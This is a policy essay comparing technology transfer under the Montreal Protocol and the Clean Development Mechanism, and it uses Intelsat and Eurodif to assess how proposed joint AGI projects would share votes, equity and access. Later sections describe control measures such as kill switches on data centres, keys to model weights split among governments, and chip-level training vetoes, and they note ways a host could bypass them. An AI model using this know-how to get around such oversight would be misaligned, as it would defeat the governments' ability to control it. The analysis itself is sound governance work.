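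### What moved under the Clean Development Mechanism

The best measurements of technology transfer under the climate regime come from the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). It let a rich country or company pay for a project that cut emissions in a poorer country, such as a wind farm in India, and count the reduction towards its own target. Technology transfer was hoped for but not required. Each project had to publish a design document, which researchers could read to see what the developer had brought from abroad.

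*The Clean Development Mechanism and the International Diffusion of Technologies* (Dechezleprêtre, Glachant and Ménière, 2008) examined 644 of the mechanism's projects. Technology transfer was claimed for about 43% of them. Roughly 9% of all projects brought in equipment alone, 15% know-how alone, and 19% both, so most transfers included know-how. Projects in the local subsidiaries of rich-country companies were considerably more likely to involve transfer, probably because the parent company did not fear creating a competitor.

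The projects that claimed technology transfer accounted for 84% of the expected emission cuts, mainly because they were larger than the others. Some of the biggest used imported equipment to destroy industrial gases. One of these gases was HFC-23, a by-product of making an HCFC, so some of the CDM's most profitable projects destroyed waste from factories that made a substitute for chemicals phased out under the Montreal Protocol.

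A larger review, *Analysis of Technology Transfer in CDM Projects* (Seres, Haites and Murphy, 2009), found claims of transfer in about 36% of 3,296 projects, a slightly lower share. A decline is not necessarily bad, because as China and Brazil built more projects of the same type, their own companies learned to supply what the first projects had imported.

These studies rely on developers' descriptions of their own projects, in which "transfer" can mean as little as buying a foreign turbine and sending two engineers on a course. Das (2011), in *Technology Transfer under the Clean Development Mechanism*, applied a stricter test to 1,000 projects. She found some transfer in 265, but in 259 of those the local learning was limited to operating and maintaining the imported equipment. This helps a power company keep its turbines running but doesn't teach anyone to manufacture them.

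### Why Montreal did better

The usual first explanation for the Montreal Protocol's greater success is the small number of producers. A few chemical companies made most CFCs, and many of them could also make the replacements, so governments knew whom to regulate and the companies had something new to sell. Greenhouse gas emitters include the world's drivers, farmers and power companies, who are too numerous to bring together. But concentration helped the phase-out much more than it helped technology transfer, because the same few firms owned the patents on HFC-134a, a CFC replacement, and a buyer with three possible suppliers had little bargaining power.

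Cheap substitutes probably did more. In India, a hydrocarbon propellant for aerosols cost between a third and a half as much as CFCs, and makers of insecticide sprays began switching to it before India joined the Protocol. Foam makers also moved quickly to cheaper, unpatented chemicals. Thailand's electronics industry cut its imports of ozone-depleting solvents by almost 95%, partly because alternatives cost little more and many firms had foreign parent companies with access to them.

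Climate technology took much longer to become cheap. Once solar panels did, they spread rapidly to poor countries through ordinary trade, with little help from Article 4.5. Most of these panels come from China, so many of the countries buying them have gained cheap electricity equipment but not an industry that makes it.

The ozone problem was easier to solve partly because of the Montreal Protocol itself. The IPCC's *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer* points out that governments agreed to the first cuts before adequate substitutes were on sale, and that this sped up innovation. A chemical company will invest more in a replacement if it knows that the old product will soon be illegal. The 1992 climate convention did not give manufacturers that certainty.

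The dedicated fund clearly helped, but equal voting does not explain much by itself. The Green Climate Fund, which the climate parties set up in 2010, also divides its seats equally between rich and poorer countries, and it has far more money than the Multilateral Fund. But the costs it would have to cover are too large for donors to promise to meet, and they are harder to calculate. Accountants can work out the extra cost of converting a refrigerator factory, while the extra cost of changing India's entire energy system depends on decades of fuel prices and growth. The HFC-134a fee also went unpaid despite equal voting, because the donors' half of the committee could block spending as easily as the recipients' half.

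Trade measures penalized countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol. Article 4 bans trade with non-members in the controlled chemicals and allows the parties to ban imports of products that contain them. Members must also discourage exports of CFC-making technology to non-members, so the Protocol limits the spread of harmful technology as well as promoting alternatives to it.

The threat of trade restrictions mattered more in some countries than in others. Thailand, which imported all its CFCs and exported electronics, joined the Protocol in 1989. South Korea was more exposed as an exporter, since the Protocol affected about 42% of its electronics exports, yet it waited until 1992, so the threat can't have been overwhelming. In India, trade played a limited role and money a larger one, according to Jha and Hoffmann's study.

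Rich states provided the money because poorer states threatened to stay out of the protocol. If India and China had filled their new refrigerators with CFCs, they could have offset much of the rich states' cuts. Preventing this for a few hundred million dollars was a bargain. Poorer states could make the same threat over climate, and their emissions matter at least as much, but cooperation there costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and rich electorates are unwilling to pay that much.

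India and China also had the most leverage before they signed, when they could still refuse to join. The HFC-134a dispute came later. They could still have invoked the clause that linked their compliance to the promised help, but by then they also had closure money to lose. A state that wants technology from a treaty would do better to get the price and the seller agreed in writing before it joins.

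### Both regimes in 2026

The Montreal Protocol now also restricts the chemicals that replaced CFCs. Since 2025 poorer states have had to keep their use of HCFCs below a third of its earlier level, and they must end nearly all use by 2030. HFCs do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the parties agreed to reduce those too. Rich states must cut them by 85% by 2036. Most poorer states had to freeze their use in 2024, while India and some others have until 2028.

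HFC-134a, which India worked hard to make, is one of the chemicals on this list. Its replacement in car air conditioners, HFO-1234yf, has revived the old argument over patents. C2ES's *Status of Legal Challenges* reports that a few multinationals have filed many of the patents on the new substitutes, and that developing countries fear higher costs and damage to their own industries. Bhushan (2016), in *Resolving the IPR Issue during HFC Phase-down*, doubts that the Fund's past experience is much of a guide, because it had dealt only with patents on production processes, in a few small projects. A patent on using the chemical in cars is harder to avoid, because it applies no matter how the chemical is made.

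The Multilateral Fund has a record budget of about $1 billion for 2024 to 2026, according to Refindustry's *MOP 35 decides to replenish of the Multilateral Fund*. New contributions, which UNEP puts at $175.2 million a year, make up only a little over half of that. Much of the rest comes from earlier contributions and other sources.

The climate regime is in worse condition. The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026. That month President Trump also ordered its withdrawal from the climate convention itself, which takes effect a year after formal notice, and his government gave up its seat on the Green Climate Fund's board. The remaining parties had agreed in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025 on a new programme to help countries carry out their technology plans, but they will have to pay for it without the United States, the world's largest economy.

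The same administration has stayed in the ozone regime. UNEP's *Decision XXXVII/19* (2025) lists the seven poorer states on the Multilateral Fund's committee for 2026, including India. The United States holds one of the other seven seats and is normally the Fund's largest contributor, providing about 22% of the total. The current budget ends in December 2026. Rich states can't take back the factories they have already helped to convert, but the Fund depends on them to agree on new money every three years.

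## Votes and shares: Intelsat, Eurodif and plans for a joint AI project

Equal voting in the Multilateral Fund did not get Indian companies the HFC-134a licence they sought. A vote gives a state little influence if others can block the decision, and even less if the country that houses the technology can ignore the result. Any state that accepts a share in a joint AI project takes both risks.

Nobody has built a joint AI project of this kind, but governments have shared other strategic technologies through jointly owned ventures. Intelsat ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites, and its members got most of what they paid for. Eurodif enriched uranium in France, but Iran, which owned a tenth of it, never received any of the uranium.

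### From consultation to physical control

The weakest decision right is consultation, in which the host tells its partners what it plans and listens to them but can still do what it wants. A seat at meetings is a little stronger, because the government's representative reads the papers and hears about changes before they happen. Early warning is useful to a ministry that needs three months to set up another model, even if its representative never votes.

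Weighted voting gives each member votes in proportion to something, usually money or use, and the value of those votes depends on who holds the rest. If one member has 52% and a simple majority decides, the other 48% can never change a result. If the rules require two-thirds, the same 48% can veto a decision but still can't pass one. A state could use a veto to keep a model's weights secret, but not to reopen an API account that the host had closed.

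Ownership is a claim on a business's profits and on the proceeds of any sale. It may or may not come with votes, and it doesn't entitle the owner to the product, so a shareholder in a bakery still has to buy bread.

Physical control means possessing something the project can't run without, such as a data centre, its power supply or part of an encryption key. It works whatever the contract says, so the Emirati government has some leverage over American-owned chips in Abu Dhabi.

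### How Intelsat divided the votes

In 1962 the US Congress created COMSAT, a private company, to set up a global satellite system with other countries. The United States could have set up the system alone, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a historical study by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. The country had a large technical lead and the necessary rockets, and COMSAT raised $200 million from investors. But President Kennedy's government wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and imposing the system on other countries would have weakened that victory.

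Intelsat's members signed an interim agreement, which took effect in Washington on 20 August 1964 (UK Treaty Series, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966). They divided the votes by expected use, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. Domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres also counted, so calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico raised the American share further. A similar formula for AI would give most of the votes to the countries that already use it most.

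Forethought gives the original American share as 60.1%. New members could take up to 17% of the votes between them, and every founder's share would shrink in proportion, but the American share could not fall below 50.5%. These figures don't quite fit together. If *q* is the original share, then

$$q \times (1 - 0.17) = 50.5\%, \qquad q \approx 60.8\%$$

so the true figure was probably nearer 61%. Either way, the United States could block anything.

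Fourteen important kinds of decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% together, so Washington also needed some European support. After 60 days without agreement, however, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for decisions on budgets, contracts, launches and satellites. The Europeans could delay a contract for two months, but they couldn't stop it if Canada, Japan and Australia sided with Washington. American negotiators had insisted on including those three countries as a counterweight to Europe.

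Even the 12.5% rule offered less protection as Intelsat grew. Newcomers could hold up to 17%, so the United States could eventually have passed any decision without the votes of any European founder. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously, so the Europeans' votes probably helped them more in bargaining before a meeting than in the vote itself.

### What the members got

Intelsat's members invested capital and paid for the service they used. In exchange they received satellite links, a return on their investment, and the right to own and run the ground stations in their territory. They also got free access to all of Intelsat's inventions and technical data. Their companies could win contracts in proportion to their country's investment, but only if they matched the competition on price and quality.

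That condition favoured the Americans. COMARA (2025) names Hughes Aircraft, TRW and Ford Aerospace as makers of Intelsat's satellites from the late 1960s to the 1980s. COMSAT, which managed the system, told its shareholders that it had awarded Hughes the contract for four Intelsat IV satellites and a prototype (Comsat, 1969). A European company could read the technical data but still had to match Hughes on price and quality. American arms export rules also made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military satellite programmes, even though the United States was its largest member.

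Definitive agreements replaced the interim arrangement in 1973, as the members had agreed. They capped the United States' vote at 40%, whatever its share of use, and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979. They also created an assembly in which each country had one vote, and a procedure for members that wanted to set up separate regional systems.

The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat, as it had expected to. It had wanted control over the early choices, especially the type of satellite, and had accepted less influence later in exchange. Both sides had also expected Europe to catch up technically, which would make its threat to build a rival system more believable.

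Within a month of the 1962 law, the US government had decided to keep poorer countries and the United Nations out of the negotiations because it expected them to demand one vote per country. Poorer countries joined later on terms that others had written, but they still gained a good deal. Washington chose satellites that stay above one point on the earth partly to reach these countries, since such satellites need simpler and cheaper ground stations. Intelsat's rules also barred it from charging members different prices, so when competition forced prices down in rich countries, it had to cut them in poor ones too.

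### Eurodif

Several European governments formed the company Eurodif in 1973 to enrich uranium for nuclear power stations. Its plant was at Tricastin in southern France. After Sweden withdrew, Iran bought in through a Franco-Iranian company, Sofidif, which held 25% of Eurodif. Iran owned 40% of Sofidif, so it indirectly owned 10% of Eurodif. The Shah's government also lent $1 billion towards the plant and expected about a tenth of the output.

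The plant started up in 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution. Iran's new government dropped most of the nuclear programme and stopped paying. When it later asked for uranium, France refused, and the two governments argued about the loan until they settled in 1991. France repaid the money with interest. Iran kept its indirect stake but received no enriched uranium, and France maintained that the delivery contract had lapsed.

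Iran's shares in Eurodif gave it no way to get the uranium once it and France had fallen out, though Iran had backed out first, so this wasn't simply a host cheating a shareholder. Belgium and Spain were also minority shareholders, and they could use the plant's fuel because they stayed on good terms with France. None of the partners could have continued without France, which owned the technology and had the plant on its soil.

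Intelsat's members were better protected against being cut off than Eurodif's, because cutting off one member also disrupted service for the others. If the United States had cut off France, Americans could no longer have called Paris by satellite, and the French owned the ground station. Eurodif could sell Iran's tenth of the enriched uranium to another buyer. A joint AI project would be more like Eurodif in this respect, since the host could stop answering requests from a member such as Brazil and lose only its payments.

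Eurodif is also a warning about proliferation. Iranian officials have since cited the project as a reason to enrich uranium at home. They may have had other motives, but a state that has paid for a share and received nothing has a good argument for building its own plant.

### Benefits and power

Writers on AI diplomacy distinguish benefit-sharing from power-sharing. Benefit-sharing gives the recipient something useful, such as a cheap API account that the provider monitors or an invitation to an ethics working group, without much changing the recipient's power relative to the giver. Power-sharing does change that balance, for example through unrestricted access to the best model or a binding vote on what the project releases.

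The line between sharing benefits and sharing power is blurred. A very large gift of money that nobody can take back begins to look like power, because the recipient can spend it on chips or an army. A useful test is whether the recipient can now refuse the giver something it couldn't refuse before. By that test, poor countries in Intelsat mainly received benefits, while the European founders had a little power from the start and considerably more after 1973.

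The distinction matters most when the leading state wants a large concession, such as an end to a rival's AI programme. AI might eventually make the leader strong enough to break any promise without consequences. A rival that expects this would want its share of power in advance, while the leader would still suffer for breaking its word.

### What the plans would give members

The plans for a joint project mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. They vary widely in how much say they give outside states.

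*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership of governments and companies that would buy or develop advanced AI and distribute it. It resembles Gavi, which buys vaccines in bulk for poor countries. The Collaborative could price access fairly, pay for models in languages that companies neglect, and limit membership to countries that accept safety rules. Several of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which would be obvious suppliers.

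The Collaborative's main purpose is access, and a member's vote would matter less than what the Collaborative could buy. If it only rented models, a host government could cut off all its members with one order to the supplier. Ho and colleagues also doubt that access alone would do much for countries that lack the schools, infrastructure and local companies to use it.

Also in 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. It would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. The members would support it collectively and share the benefits fairly, and companies could still make narrow systems. MAGIC would give governments a say over whether anyone builds AGI at all, which is worth more than a discount on using it. But Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis don't claim to show how to get governments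 to agree to the ban.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading Western AI companies. He models it on the F-35 fighter programme, in which partner countries fall into three tiers. A country's tier reflects how much it pays, and affects how much technology it receives, which contracts it can bid for and when it gets its aircraft.

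Allies would have no formal votes. Belfield considers unanimity, one vote per country and votes weighted by financial contribution, and thinks all of them risk either deadlock or the United States being outvoted. He expects the United States to notify and consult its allies before deciding. Their influence would come from the terms they negotiated before joining, from raising objections, and from the possibility of their leaving.

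Users in each partner country could connect to the finished model through a central API, or the project could send the weights to a licensed company or public agency there, which would adapt the model and sell access locally. Inspectors would check that the licensee didn't copy the weights or train the model to have dangerous abilities. Belfield compares this to shipping reactor fuel from a central enrichment plant, although weights, unlike fuel, can be copied. For an ally worried about being cut off, the licensed copy would be worth far more than consultation.

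*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) proposes leaving AGI development to one or more companies and encouraging people and governments worldwide to buy their shares. The host government would set the safety rules. The plan also calls for stronger corporate governance and protection against expropriation. It requires less institution-building than a treaty organisation, and foreign governments could start immediately by buying any shares on sale.

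If the AI company were worth $1 trillion, a 1% stake would cost $10 billion, more than some poor countries' governments spend in a year, and 1% of the votes would seldom decide anything. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises a deeper objection, that company law was never designed to govern political power. A chief executive who controlled AGI might outwit the board or ignore it. The host government could also ignore foreign shareholders, and Iran's experience with Eurodif suggests that they could then hope for a refund at best.

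### The 2026 plan

The most detailed scheme is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a plan for an "Intelsat for AGI" that includes a draft treaty. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the supply of chips. The plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership easier.

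The members would hire one or more AI companies to do the work, and stop training frontier models outside the project. The plan divides the equity as follows:

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | None promised to non-members |
| Later members and private investors | 23% | Countries only |

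A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the vote. These decisions include which company does the work, what principles the AI follows, and when to deploy a model or release its weights.

The two-thirds rule is less protective than it looks, because its effect depends on what the fraction is of. Suppose only equity that carries votes counts, and at first only the founders hold any. The American share of the vote is then

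$$\frac{52}{52 + 15} \approx 78\%$$

and the United States passes every major decision by itself. It would lose that power only when other countries held at least 26 points of voting equity, of which the eight founders have 15. If all equity counts instead, the founders have 67% altogether, barely over the threshold. Until some later member voted with them, almost any founder could then block a major decision by itself. The plan says the United States would have 52% of the votes, which fits this second reading better.

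The main text also requires two-thirds of the founding countries, or six of the nine, to agree, so any four founders could block a major decision, however small their shares. This is the strongest protection the allies would have, but the draft treaty leaves it out. The omission may be an oversight, since Forethought describes the whole scheme as work in progress whose details are almost certainly wrong, but an ally's lawyers should still look at it first.

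### What the plan would give outsiders

A country outside the project could stay in good standing if it didn't train very large models without permission and didn't attack the members. It would get cheap but restricted API access, trade in AI products, a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate its sovereignty, and a share of the profits. A country that lost its good standing would lose all of these and be shut out of AI-related trade.

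The project would divide half of the 10% reserve equally between countries and half by population. If it paid out $1 trillion in profits in one year, the reserve's share would be $100 billion, and each of about 190 countries would receive about $263 million plus roughly $6 per inhabitant. Kenya would get about $11 per person. Tuvalu, with around 10,000 people, would get more than $26,000 per person.

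Outsiders would apparently also lose the ability to buy frontier chips, since the draft treaty lists it among the extra benefits of membership. Most countries can buy at least some of these chips today, with a licence if necessary. Members would vote on who was in good standing, so a non-member could lose its income, API access and trade without having a say. The plan therefore offers outsiders quite generous benefits, if the promises hold, but no power.

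The plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Members' say | What members receive | What others receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Collaborative, Ho and colleagues | Not specified | Access suited to their needs | A reason to join |
| MAGIC | Collective control | Shared benefits | A world without rival AGI projects |
| Allied partnership, Belfield | Consultation and the right to leave | An API, or weights held by a licensee | Left for later research |
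| Open global investment, Bostrom | Shareholder rights | Profits | The chance to buy shares |
| Intelsat for AGI, Forethought | Weighted votes, perhaps with a veto for four founders | Profits, chips and influence | API access and part of the 10% |

### Would sharing votes spread the technology?

A seat on the board gives a government a vote but no dangerous capability that a thief could copy, whereas a licensed copy of the weights is worth stealing as soon as it arrives. A joint project might also reduce the number of places where dangerous models exist, if members kept their promise to stop building their own.

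However, members can vote to distribute what they own. Intelsat gave its members free access to all its technical information, and a country that had paid billions towards an AI model would have a fair case for asking for the weights. The American veto in Forethought's plan limits this danger, since on the usual reading a two-thirds majority is impossible without the United States. But the United States might still agree to share weights to keep an important ally in the project.

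Each extra copy adds risk. Suppose every holder of the weights has a 3% chance of losing them to thieves in a given year, and the thefts are independent. With nine holders, the chance of at least one theft is

$$1 - 0.97^9 \approx 24\%$$

compared with 3% for one. The numbers are invented, and an attacker would go for the weakest holder rather than choosing at random. They still show why Belfield wants every licensee monitored, and why a central API is so much safer.

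People can leak methods even if the weights never move. A joint project would have foreign staff, foreign officials and more meetings. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that preventing the technology from spreading would be hard, if not impossible. Belfield says these discussions are haunted by Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship who passed secrets from the American atomic bomb project to the Soviet Union. But several Americans did the same, so excluding foreigners would not have made the project safe.

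The effect on safety is just as disputed. If several governments must agree before the project deploys a model, one reckless leader can't deploy it alone, and officials have to explain their evidence to people who may disagree. The same rule is dangerous when a model already in service turns out to help people make weapons, because the governments may take too long to agree on withdrawing it. Intelsat allowed 60 days before it relaxed its voting rule, while the June 2026 order against Anthropic began and ended within 18 days.

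The obvious remedy is to require fewer votes to suspend a deployment than to approve one. Approval might take six of the nine founders, while any two could suspend a deployment for two weeks pending a full vote. Publishing weights should need the most votes, because nobody can reverse it. Once hospitals rely on the service, two angry governments could use the threat of suspension against the other seven. Requiring a fresh vote after two weeks would limit the damage.

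### What would make the host obey?

A vote against the host is useful only if the host would lose more by ignoring the vote than by accepting it. The law alone gives little assurance, because international judges cannot restart a data centre in Texas. A treaty might promise members access, but the host's export controls could still forbid the company to provide it, as Anthropic's foreign customers found in June.

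A weakness of Forethought's draft treaty is that it counts enforcement as a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes. The United States has 52%, so the other members could never vote to enforce the treaty against it.

Physical control is meant to make up for this. The plan puts half the computing power outside the United States and gives the leaders of all the founding countries access to kill switches that shut down the data centres. If technically feasible, it would also encrypt the weights and give each founder part of the key, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders.

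Cryptographers have a standard method for splitting a key like this. To require six of nine governments, they hide the key *s* in a curve with five random coefficients:

$$f(x) = s + a_1x + a_2x^2 + a_3x^3 + a_4x^4 + a_5x^5$$

Each government gets one point on the curve. Any six governments can combine their points to determine the curve and recover *s*, but five can learn nothing about *s* from theirs, because for every possible key there is a curve that passes through all five points.

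Encryption protects weights in storage, but a data centre has to decrypt them to run the model. A host that controlled the building might then copy them, unless the chips were designed to stop their owner from reading the weights. It could also disconnect a kill switch before anyone used it. Putting machines on allied soil gives allies a better guarantee, since American engineers can't easily seize a data centre in Japan. If the model was already running there, Japan might keep its service after the United States broke the agreement. But another site also gives thieves another target, so allies would gain security against the host at some extra risk of proliferation.

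Belfield makes a related proposal for controlling chips, in which the chips in a large cluster would start a training run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic signature. He compares this to giving each party a veto. These vetoes would be harder to ignore than votes granted by a written agreement, but the chips don't have this feature yet, and it would control whether training starts, not how a finished model is used.

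Leverage from outside the project may be more dependable. The United States needs chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and chips from Taiwan, and it will need new ones every year. Belfield thinks allies could threaten to use their chips, energy and researchers for a project of their own, though he doubts that East Asian allies would risk losing American military protection. A continuing supply gives much more leverage than a single payment. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the American atomic bomb project, but they had no say in its decisions and were denied access to the bomb after the war. By then they had little left to withhold, much like Iran after it lent its billion dollars.

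Timing also favours the host more than it did in the 1960s. Intelsat's other members could reasonably accept poor terms at first, because Europe was catching up and the United States had promised to renegotiate. Forethought copies this promise in its draft, with a new agreement due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. But if AGI greatly strengthens the country that controls it, the allies will have less to bargain with by then. The time to settle important terms, including where the machines are located, is before joining, as India found with the Montreal Protocol.

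European countries negotiated with Washington as a bloc over Intelsat in 1964, and Forethought suggests that America's allies form a coalition before talks on AGI begin. The eight allies it has in mind supply chip equipment, money and talent. Neither such a coalition nor American consent is likely soon. Britain had to lobby Washington this year to regain early access for its safety testers, which is a much smaller request than a kill switch.
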